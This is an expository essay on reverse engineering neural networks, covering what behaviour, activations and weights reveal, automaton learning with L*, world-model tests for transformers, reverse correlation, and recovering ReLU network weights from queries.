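# Reverse engineering neural networks: what behaviour, population recordings and single-unit recordings can reveal

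## What does it mean to reverse engineer a neural network?

Reverse engineering a device means working out how it operates by studying the device itself, usually because the plans are missing. The makers of an artificial neural network have plans only for its training. They write the code that trains the network, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover what a network has learned, and neuroscientists have faced much the same problem with brains for far longer. How far an investigator gets depends partly on what she can measure, which ranges from the network's outputs to every number inside it.

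### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. One exercise in Northwestern University's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* gives a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. A common choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so with ReLU the activation is also 0.87.

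A single unit can compute only some functions. A ReLU unit, for example, cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. To give 0 on the input (0,0), its bias *b* cannot be positive. To give 1 on (1,0) and (0,1), both of its weights must equal 1 − *b*. The sum on (1,1) is then 2 − *b*, which is at least 2, but XOR requires 0. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) makes the same point about the simpler all-or-nothing units of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and solves the problem by adding a second stage.

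Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between the inputs and the output is a hidden layer. Kang's lecture slides *Deep feedforward networks* set out a network for XOR with two hidden ReLU units and an output that is a weighted sum of their activations. These weights do the job:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

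On the input (1,1), $h_1$ has activation 2 and $h_2$ has activation 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. On (1,0), the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. In effect, $h_1$ counts the ones, and $h_2$ corrects the count when there are two.

There is another way to do it. University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* splits XOR into "the first input and not the second, or the second and not the first". With ReLU units that becomes

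$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

and the four answers are the same as before. Call the first network the counting network and the other the comparing network.

### Predicting, copying and explaining

Reverse engineering a neural network can mean predicting its outputs, copying its weights, or explaining its mechanism, which consists of the components and the causal relations among them that produce its behaviour.

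Predicting what a system does, copying it and explaining how it works are different achievements, as a supermarket till shows. A shopper who adds up the prices in her head can predict the total every time without knowing what is inside the till. A factory could copy the till part by part and sell working copies although nobody there knew what any of the parts was for. An engineer may know exactly how the till adds (column by column from the right, carrying a digit when a column passes 9) and still be unable to predict the bill, because she has not seen the price list. She also could not draw the wiring from that knowledge, since many different wirings carry digits. The three are not entirely separate, because anyone with an exact copy can predict the total by running it, but the copy does not explain how the till works.

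Restoring what a neural system does requires knowing what it computes, but very little about how. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, mention cochlear and retinal implants, with which engineers try to restore the input–output behaviour of a damaged system. A model can also fit neural activity well but have the wrong wiring. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes an automated search for models of the neural activity of a simulated zebrafish, whose true circuit the researchers knew. In that circuit, one population of cells depends on input from another population upstream. When the search had no information about the wiring, its highest-scoring model relied on loops within the downstream population instead. When the researchers supplied a map of which connections exist, without their strengths,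 the search recovered both the signs and the relative sizes of the upstream connections.

People who work with large neural networks can usually copy them but not explain them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that researchers have a complete description of their networks, including every weight and elementary operation, but still cannot say how a network distinguishes a cat from a dog except by referring to the weights. In their view, an explanation has to be compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose, whereas nobody has found such rules for Go. They suspected that networks trained on complicated tasks are more like Go, because most of what these networks contain is detail about a complicated world.

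That was a reasonable view in 2019, although there were already exceptions. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, and then traced the sign and strength of its connections. They had reason to expect a network that looked for matching points, but found that it mostly used negative weights to suppress false matches, an explanation that fits in one sentence. Researchers have since described circuits in language models, meaning subsets of the components that they claim carry out a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one that picks out the indirect object of a clause. These are accounts of single behaviours, and Lillicrap and Kording's complaint still holds for large networks as a whole.

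Gurushankar and Grover propose a test for whether someone has reverse engineered a system, based on the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's claim that to understand a radio is to be able to fix it. The person must name a smallest set of changes that would give the system some other desired behaviour, using limited memory, which rules out trying every possibility. The test is easy to pass for the counting network. Changing the weight −2 to −1 makes it compute OR instead of XOR, and anyone who understands what $h_2$ does can see why. Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no algorithm can meet their standard for every system and every desired behaviour. But the proof concerns arbitrary systems, and they solve several small cases themselves, so it is weak evidence about whether any particular network can be reverse engineered.

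### Marr's three levels

An explanation can also be correct but answer a different question from the one asked. The usual way to separate these questions comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguished four levels of description. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) reduced them to three and illustrated them with a cash register.

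The top level, the computational theory, is an account of what the device computes and why. The till adds rather than multiplies because addition is defined by the conditions people expect a bill to meet: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds on paper may follow the same algorithm as the till, using very different hardware.

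The levels constrain one another only loosely. The counting and comparing networks match at the top level, since both compute whether two bits differ, but not at the middle level. Cells and synapses are a brain's hardware, but an artificial network's units and weights are numbers in a program that can run on many kinds of chip. Researchers who study a network's mechanism rarely care about the chip, so they usually treat units and weights as the bottom level, as they would cells and synapses in a brain.

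Marr developed this scheme after becoming disappointed with explanations based on single cells. Physiologists had recorded from single nerve cells with great success in the 1950s and 1960s, and Horace Barlow concluded that describing what these cells do and how they influence one another would be enough to understand the nervous system. Marr had believed something similar, but by the early 1970s he had doubts. He argued that finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would show that the cell exists, but not why it does or how to build one. He also remarked that recording from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to show what any of them is for. Jonas and Kording later tested this idea on a real microprocessor.

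Behaviour can provide evidence about which algorithm a system uses, so Marr's levels should not be matched to fineness of measurement, with behaviour assigned to the top level and cells to the bottom. Different algorithms fail in different ways under hard conditions, and these failures are visible from outside. Marr reports that experiments on human perception did most to persuade him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes a similar point about artificial networks, that behaviour continues to constrain hypotheses about mechanism long after it has shown what needs explaining.

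### A scale of measurements

The resolution of a measurement is how fine it is, and most measurements fall into four levels. The coarsest is behaviour, the outputs that a system gives to chosen inputs. A query is one such input together with its output. The second level summarises many units at once, for example with an average or the output of a probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen variable from the activations. The third level is the activations of single units, and the finest is the weights. An investigator with black-box access can only make queries. White-box access also lets her read and change activations and weights.

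Whether to observe or to intervene is a separate decision, and it arises at every step. With behaviour, one can watch the outputs on whatever inputs happen to arrive, or choose an input and alter one part of it. The counting network has an example of each:

| Resolution | Observing, on input (1,1) | Intervening, on input (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The output is 0 | Switch the second input to 0: the output becomes 1 |
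| Summary of units | The mean hidden activation is 1.5 | Add 1 to both hidden activations: the output falls to −1 |
| Single unit | $h_2$ has activation 1 | Hold $h_2$ at 0: the output becomes 2 |
| Weight | The weight from $h_2$ to the output is −2 | Change it to −1.5: the output becomes 0.5 |

Holding a unit at a fixed value, or removing it, is called ablation; neuroscientists call the equivalent a lesion. The two columns support different claims. As Hu and colleagues stress, a variable may be readable from a network's activations even though nothing downstream uses it, and only an intervention can show whether it is used. Even then, we may know that a component matters without knowing what it does.

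For an ordinary deterministic network, the bottom row contains all the information in the others, because the weights and layout are enough to compute every activation and output. Once all the weights are known, a coarser measurement adds no information, but it may still be the better way to find an explanation. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of object (unit, circuit, or pattern across a population) as a hypothesis to test rather than settling it before the work starts.

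### What the measurements can determine

If an investigator can feed only zeros and ones into the two XOR networks, both will give her the same four answers, so she cannot identify which algorithm a network uses. A property is identifiable if the permitted measurements determine it uniquely, apart from differences the investigator has agreed in advance to ignore. If she can also enter fractions, and these two networks are the only candidates, one more query is enough, because on (0.5, 0.5) the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0. But if the network could be any network at all, five queries are not enough, because many other networks would fit all five answers. Identifiability therefore depends on both the permitted measurements and the range of candidates.

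It also depends on which differences are ignored. The standard example is the order of the units. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ in either network, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. Such a change is called a symmetry, and ReLU networks have others of this kind. A layer of 100 units has more than $10^{157}$ orderings, and behaviour alone cannot reveal which one is in the computer's memory. The mechanism is identical in all of them, so the order matters only to someone who wants to edit a particular file of weights.

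Ignoring the order of the hidden units also affects what counts as evidence. On the input (0,1), the hidden activations are 1 and 0 in the counting network, and 0 and 1 in the comparing network. This difference could be due only to how the units are labelled, and the mean activation is 0.5 in both networks. A second input distinguishes them, because the same unit is active on (0,1) and (1,0) in the counting network, while a different unit is active on each in the comparing network. Relabelling the units cannot remove this difference.

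Other ambiguities matter more because they hide differences in mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse small networks in which two units go unrecorded, each passing on its signal with a certain reliability. Recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the two reliabilities, so a mechanism with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 can't be distinguished from one with 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand, once, makes the difference visible in the recordings.

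The same work also shows what behaviour does not settle about trained networks, rather than textbook ones. He and colleagues took 30 networks that had learned to report with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In each network, they looked for the smallest set of units that carries the answer. They tested a set by replacing its activations with those from another sequence and checking whether the output matched that sequence's answer in more than 90% of cases. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

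Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, asked what minimal set of measurements would lead to understanding an artificial network, given that everything about it can be inspected. There is probably no single answer, because "understanding" covers so many claims. For example, four queries are enough to establish that a network computes XOR on two bits, but no number of queries on bits can establish whether it does so by counting or by comparing its inputs. For networks whose workings nobody wrote down, we need to find out which claims can be settled by behaviour, which by population recordings and which by single-unit recordings.

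## What can be learned from inputs and outputs alone?

Behaviour is sometimes enough to build a model that gives the right output for every possible input. The clearest cases are finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and reads a sequence of symbols one at a time. Its current state is its only memory of earlier symbols, and that state and the next symbol together determine which state follows. In the simplest version, each state has a yes or no answer, and the machine outputs the answer of its final state.

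One such machine, the parity machine, answers yes if it has read an odd number of 1s. He and colleagues' 30 networks learned this task. The machine needs only two states, even and odd. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

### Moore's experiments

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine by feeding it symbols and watching its outputs. She may learn more if she can restart it. Suppose states A, B and C all give the same output, a 0 takes both A and B to the same next state, and a 1 takes both A and C to the same next state. If she has a single copy and cannot restart it, she cannot tell that it started in A, because her first symbol erases the difference between A and one of the others. Moore described a four-state machine with this property. With several copies in the same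 starting state, she could try both symbols. Engineers can restart an artificial network as often as they like, but an animal may remember the last trial. The results below all assume restarts.

Even with restarts, no finite set of queries can identify a machine without a limit on its number of states. Suppose an experimenter has tested the parity machine on every sequence of up to 20 symbols. A machine with 43 states can track both the parity and the length of its input, so it can give the same answers on all of those sequences and the opposite answer on every longer one. Testing up to 30 symbols would rule out this machine, but not one with 63 states that switches after 30 symbols. Moore proved that for every machine and every finite experiment, some other machine gives the same results in that experiment but behaves differently outside it.

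An investigator who knows that a machine has at most *n* states can determine its behaviour by trying every input sequence of up to 2*n* − 2 symbols. This works because any two such machines that behave differently will give different answers to at least one of those sequences. To see why, suppose the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in total, are sorted into two groups by their answers. A group is then split whenever its members give different answers one symbol later, two symbols later and so on. If an extra symbol splits no group, further symbols never will, so every useful symbol adds at least one group. There can be at most 2*n* groups, and the sorting starts with two, so 2*n* − 2 symbols are enough. With zeros and ones as inputs, that means 7 sequences for two states, 524,287 for ten, and more than $10^{29}$ for fifty.

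Some machines require a long search. Moore's example was a combination lock. A machine with 22 states can accept one sequence of 20 zeros and ones and reject everything else. There are more than a million sequences of that length, and each wrong guess rules out only one.

### What counts as a state

John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s how to define a machine's states without opening it. Two histories, meaning two sequences that the machine may have read so far, share a state if no continuation separates them. In symbols, *x* and *y* share a state when, for every continuation *z*,

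$$xz \text{ gets the answer yes} \iff yz \text{ gets the answer yes}.$$

The histories 1 and 0100 lead to the same state of the parity machine, because both contain an odd number of ones and any further input affects them alike. The history 11 leads to a different state, because the machine already gives it a different answer. Every history belongs with either 1 or 11, so the machine needs two states. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) states the general result, Nerode's theorem, that a finite-state machine can produce a given behaviour exactly when the histories fall into a finite number of such groups. The smallest such machine has one state for each group. No finite-state machine can check whether brackets balance, for example, because each further opening bracket requires one more closing bracket, so each depth of nesting needs its own state, and the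 depth has no limit.

States in this sense are defined by behaviour, not hardware. Rabin and Scott wrote that they were "not concerned with how the machine is built but with what it can do". A network may store one state as many different activation patterns, and two networks with the same behaviour have the same states even if their mechanisms differ.

### Angluin's algorithm

Trying every sequence is wasteful, because the answers so far usually suggest what to try next. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gave an algorithm, L*, that uses earlier answers to choose new queries. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query is an ordinary query on a single sequence. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes a complete machine and is told whether it matches the system. If it does not, the reply includes a counterexample, which is a sequence on which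 the two disagree.

The version in University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, keeps two lists. The access words are sequences that lead to different states, and the test words are continuations that separate those states. Both lists start with only the empty sequence. The investigator extends each access word by each possible symbol and checks whether the result behaves like an access word she already has. If it doesn't, she has found a new state. For the parity machine this takes five membership queries:

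| Sequence | Answer | What the investigator concludes |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | The first state answers no |
| 0 | no | From the first state, 0 leads back to it |
| 1 | yes | From the first state, 1 leads to a second state, which answers yes |
| 10 | yes | From the second state, 0 leads back to it |
| 11 | no | From the second state, 1 leads to the first |

She now knows where each symbol leads from each state, so she proposes the machine with those transitions in an equivalence query. The answer is yes, so she has finished.

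The same notes include a machine whose states are harder to find. It reads sequences of *a*'s and *b*'s and outputs yes when the number of *b*'s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Neither *a* nor *b* alone gets a yes, so the first proposal has a single state and always outputs no. The counterexample *bbb* lets the investigator see that the proposal was wrong to treat *b* like the empty sequence, because adding *bb* gives a yes after *b* but a no after the empty sequence. She makes *b* an access word and *bb* a test word. Her second proposal has two states but still always outputs no, so she uses *bbb* as a counterexample again and finds all four states.

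For a machine with *m* states and *k* symbols, L* needs at most *m* equivalence queries, plus at most $m^2(1+k)$ membership queries to fill in the lists and $m \log_2 \ell$ to analyse the counterexamples, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest one. For ten states and two symbols, that is at most 300 membership queries plus a few dozen if the counterexamples are short, compared with 524,287 for the exhaustive test.

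This saving depends on the equivalence queries, which nobody with only black-box access can answer for certain. For the combination lock, for example, the first proposal is a machine that always outputs no, and the only possible counterexample is the combination itself.

### Extracting machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of activations after each symbol, so it resembles a machine whose state is a list of numbers. Researchers have extracted finite-state machines, or automata, from such networks since the 1990s, and Barez and colleagues count this work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability.

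Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L* for this. They answered membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they built a second, approximate machine by dividing the activation space into regions and treating each region as a state. They compared this machine with the one L* proposed, and where the two disagreed on an input, they ran the network on it to see which was right. If the L* proposal was wrong, the input was a counterexample. If the second machine was wrong, they divided a region further. The method therefore uses activations as well as behaviour, although the network's output confirms every counterexample.

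Weiss and colleagues' extraction method worked well when the network had learned a simple machine. They trained networks on seven standard benchmark tasks, which need up to five states, and recovered the correct machine for each in under two seconds. For networks trained on random ten-state machines with three symbols, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences on average, even for sequences 1,000 symbols long. An older method, which divides the range of every activation into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks.

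Other networks had learned something different from what their makers intended. One was trained to recognise simple email addresses and reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. Using its activations, Weiss and colleagues found within seconds that it also accepted "25.net". When they searched by random sampling instead, they found no counterexamples in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied at the start. For two networks that had learned to match brackets, they extracted machines that matched brackets to a depth of 8 using the activations, but only to depths of 2 and 3 using random sampling. Both methods ran L* on the same networks, so the difference came from access to the activations, which showed which inputs were worth trying.

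This still doesn't fully answer an equivalence query, because the two approximate machines can agree with each other and both be wrong. In one run, the procedure accepted a two-state machine that fitted its network badly. It never found a usable model of the email network. The machine it proposed after 178 seconds had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training sequences.

### Testing a language model against a known machine

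If the correct machine is already known, the Myhill–Nerode idea can be used to test whether a network has learned it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops such a test for models that predict the next symbol. It is meant to replace the usual check of whether the model's top prediction is a legal move. The paper shows the weakness of that check with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, and in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

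Vafa and colleagues test longer continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it assigns every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, such as 0.01. For *compression*, they choose two histories that lead to the same true state and check whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The pair scores 1 if it does and 0 if there is any discrepancy. For *distinction*, they choose two histories that lead to different states and find the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts only after the first history. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts only after the first history that are in fact legal only after it.

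They tried this on transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
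|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model in the first row found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys, so a model can have a low score and still do very well at the task it was trained for. But Vafa and colleagues then forced it to take detours by replacing some of its turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its routes when 75% of the turns were random.

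That last result suggests that distinction matters more than compression for coping with detours, since the random-walk model failed half the compression tests. Compression is also a strict test. With a threshold of 0.01, a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other counts as a disagreement, though Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds and acceptance rules.

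They also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. A puzzle's state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the best compression score, 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would perform. But ordinary accuracy tests would miss the gap between solving the puzzles and tracking their states.

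### Reverse correlation

Neuroscientists often use reverse correlation to study systems that take images or sounds, which are long lists of continuous numbers. They feed in random noise, record the response to each sample, and average the samples, weighting each one by the strength of the response. If the response is either a spike or no spike, this means averaging the inputs that came before a spike. The average is an estimate of the filter, the pattern to which the system responds.

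The method assumes that the system works like a single unit, with the filter **k** as its weights on the input **x** and a fixed function *f* applied to the sum. It also assumes that the noise values are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Over *N* trials the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbf{k}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \text{where } y_i = f(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i),$$

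and as *N* grows it approaches **k** multiplied by the average slope of *f*. Noise at right angles to the filter has no effect on the response, so it averages out and only the part along **k** is left.

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, its filter is (2, 1), *f* is ReLU, and each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. (These inputs aren't normally distributed, but the method still works for a ReLU without a bias.) The inputs (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1) produce responses of 3, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying each input by its response and averaging gives (1, 0.5), which is the filter at half its size.

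Now suppose the unit squares the sum instead. The responses are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the average is (0, 0). An input and its negative produce the same response, so they cancel, and more trials will not help. Many cells in the visual cortex pose this problem because they respond to a bar whether it is lighter or darker than its background. The usual remedy is to average products of pairs of inputs, again with the responses as weights. In the example, the average of $x_1x_2$ is 4, which is twice the product of the two filter weights. With normally distributed noise, these averages recover the whole filter except for its sign, which no query can reveal because **k** and −**k** produce identical responses.

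Reverse correlation fails in the same way on one of the two XOR networks, the comparing network. It returns zero because this network computes the absolute difference between its inputs. For the counting network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a filter of about (0.34, 0.34). These results distinguish the two networks but are not enough to reconstruct either one. Carefully chosen queries can reveal far more than noise, and for some ReLU networks they recover the weights.

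### Whether behaviour should come first

All of these methods need someone to choose which behaviour to study and which inputs to try. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that neuroscientists had come to neglect this work in favour of new tools for recording and manipulating cells. They said researchers should usually break a behaviour down into its component processes through careful experiments before looking for the cells that carry them out. One of their examples was the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know all of its cells and connections, but only partly understand how these produce its behaviour.

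Another of their examples is the mirror neuron, a kind of cell in monkeys that fires both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual do the same. Many researchers concluded that these cells let the monkey understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. Research on young zebrafish shows the order they prefer, with behaviour studied first. By watching freely swimming fish, researchers learned that the eyes turn towards each other only during hunting. They could then use this eye movement to check whether a fish held still in front of a screen was hunting the artificial prey.

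The reductionist philosopher John Bickle takes molecular biology as the model for neuroscience. In his view, researchers explain a behaviour by intervening on cells or molecules and tracking the effect on what the animal does. He thinks psychological descriptions help them find where to intervene but add nothing to the explanation afterwards. Krakauer and colleagues argue against relying on neural data alone because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. This also supports the reductionist side, because it means that behavioural work alone cannot show which circuit a particular animal has.

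Artificial networks provide evidence for both sides. In the taxi experiment, a probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time, and only behavioural tests revealed how poorly the models tracked the map. In the email network, random queries found no errors, but Weiss and colleagues found them by using the activations. In both cases, the researchers could recognise a failure only because they had an exact description of the correct behaviour (a street map for the taxi models and a rule for valid addresses for the email network). This supports Krakauer and colleagues' claim that researchers need to specify the behaviour before looking inside, but not their claim that the behavioural experiments should be finished first.

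## When do inputs and outputs determine the weights?

Queries can let an investigator predict a network's outputs, and for many ReLU networks they also determine the weights, apart from a few differences that don't affect the outputs. A ReLU unit is off, with an activation of zero, until its weighted sum becomes positive. The network's output usually shows where that happens. While no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the graph of its output against its input is straight. When a unit switches, its contribution to the slope appears or disappears, and the graph has a kink.

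### Reading weights from kinks

Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$$

The first unit is on when *x* is above 1, and the second is on when *x* is below 2. The slope is therefore 2 when *x* is below 1, where only the second unit is on; 5 between 1 and 2, where both are on; and 3 above 2, where only the first is on. Someone who sees only the outputs finds a kink at *x* = 1, where the slope rises by 3, and another at *x* = 2, where it falls by 2.

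These jumps don't show which way each unit faces. The function 3 ReLU(*x* − 1) is flat and then rises, while 3 ReLU(1 − *x*) falls and then is flat, but the slope of each increases by 3 at the kink. The slope at the far left settles the matter, because a unit that faces right is off there and contributes nothing:

| Unit with its kink at 1 | Unit with its kink at 2 | Slope at the far left |
|---|---|---|
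| Faces right | Faces right | 0 |
| Faces left | Faces right | −3 |
| Faces right | Faces left | 2 |
| Faces left | Faces left | −1 |

The measured slope is 2, so the first unit faces right and the second faces left.

No query can determine the order of the units or their scale. In any ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. For example, 3 ReLU(*x* − 1) is the same function as 1.5 ReLU(2*x* − 2). Reordering and rescaling are the two standard symmetries of ReLU networks. Neither changes what any unit responds to, so investigators usually fix the scale by convention, for example by giving every unit an incoming weight vector of length 1. A negative factor would make the unit active on the opposite side of its threshold, so the side on which it is active is a real property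 of the network.

Some networks have further ambiguities. If the jumps in the example were +3 and −3, the slope at the far left would be 0 whether both units faced right or both faced left. In fact

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) \quad\text{and}\quad 3 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$$

are the same function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any ambiguity beyond reordering and rescaling a hidden symmetry.

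### Boundaries that bend

With two inputs, a first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and with more inputs, along a flat surface (a hyperplane). The position and tilt of this boundary determine the unit's weights and bias, except for their overall scale and sign. Units in later layers are harder to recover because their inputs have already passed through other ReLUs.

Suppose the first layer computes ReLU($x_1$) and ReLU($x_2$), and a second-layer unit receives the input ReLU($x_1$) + 2 ReLU($x_2$) − 2. Where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, this unit switches on or off along the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$, which runs from (0,1) to (2,0). Where $x_2$ is negative, ReLU($x_2$) is zero, so the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 2$. Where $x_1$ is negative, it is the horizontal line $x_2 = 1$. The boundary therefore bends twice, once at each place where it crosses the boundary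 of a first-layer unit. The slanted part has slope −1/2, so the weight on ReLU($x_2$) must be twice the weight on ReLU($x_1$). If the weight on ReLU($x_2$) had been 4, the slope would have been −1/4.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves three theorems based on this observation. The theorems assume that every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, and that the output function changes whenever any unit switches. The second assumption fails if, for example, a whole layer is off for some inputs, because earlier units then cannot affect the output.

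Their first theorem is that a unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. So if two boundaries cross and one bends, that one belongs to the unit in the later layer, and if neither bends, the units share a layer. The boundaries therefore reveal the architecture, meaning the number of layers and units in each. The second theorem is that if the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere, the boundaries also determine the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling. The third is that an algorithm can find the architecture, weights and biases from queries alone.

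All three theorems allow for exceptional networks, but these have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing one. Weights chosen by hand can easily be exceptional. In the comparing network for XOR, both hidden units switch along the line $x_1 = x_2$, so counting boundaries would give one unit instead of two. The counting network's units switch along two parallel lines, so counting boundaries would give the correct number.

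### Rolnick and Körding's algorithm

The algorithm first searches for kinks along long random lines through the input space. Around each kink, it searches many short lines for nearby points on the same boundary and fits a flat surface to them. It then checks for kinks at distant points on that surface. If it finds them, the surface is the boundary of a first-layer unit. If not, the boundary must bend somewhere in between, so the algorithm saves the original point for a later layer. In the example above, the point (2, −1) lies on the second-layer unit's boundary, and the surface fitted around it is the line $x_1 = 2$. There is no kink at (2, 5), which is on the same line, so the unit cannot be in the first layer.

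For the second layer, the algorithm starts from a saved point and follows the boundary that point lies on until it crosses a first-layer unit's boundary, which has already been identified. The change of direction at the crossing gives one weight. The algorithm continues until the boundary has crossed the boundaries of all the first-layer units, then repeats the process from the other saved points. The crossings also determine which way the first-layer units face, because each one adds an equation and there are soon more equations than unknown directions. The algorithm recovers later layers in the same way.

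Rolnick and Körding tested the algorithm on untrained networks and on networks trained either to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The theorem covers networks of any depth, so the algorithm fell well short of it in practice. The algorithm also sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights, because some pairs of boundaries never crossed. Some of these weights could not be recovered from inputs and outputs by any algorithm. If a second-layer unit is off whenever a certain first-layer unit is on, the weight between them never affects the output, so a slightly different weight would produce the same behaviour.

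Rolnick and Körding also hoped the approach would be useful in neuroscience, where physiologists can record from some cells but must infer the connections from cells they can't reach. They note that Heggelund did something similar in 1981, choosing inputs that pushed individual cells past their thresholds one at a time. But the algorithm looks for small changes in slope, and they acknowledge that adding noise to a network's output makes it fail. That is a serious obstacle with nerve cells, whose responses vary from trial to trial.

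### How often are the weights identifiable?

Whether the function determines the weights is a separate question from whether an algorithm can find them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reviews two partial answers to the first question. Some networks whose layers never get wider from input to output have no hidden symmetries, and the same is true of some networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends this to nearly every architecture. It proves that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there are settings of the weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling, and that this remains true if those weights change slightly.

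Each hidden unit has one arbitrary scale, so the number of independent quantities that determine the function can be as high as the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. The counting network's architecture has nine weights and biases and two hidden units, which leaves seven.

But the theorem doesn't establish what share of networks has this property. Grigsby and colleagues estimated that share for networks with random starting weights, and found that it fell towards 0 as they added layers and rose towards 1 as they widened the layers and the input. Depth is therefore a problem even with unlimited computing time.

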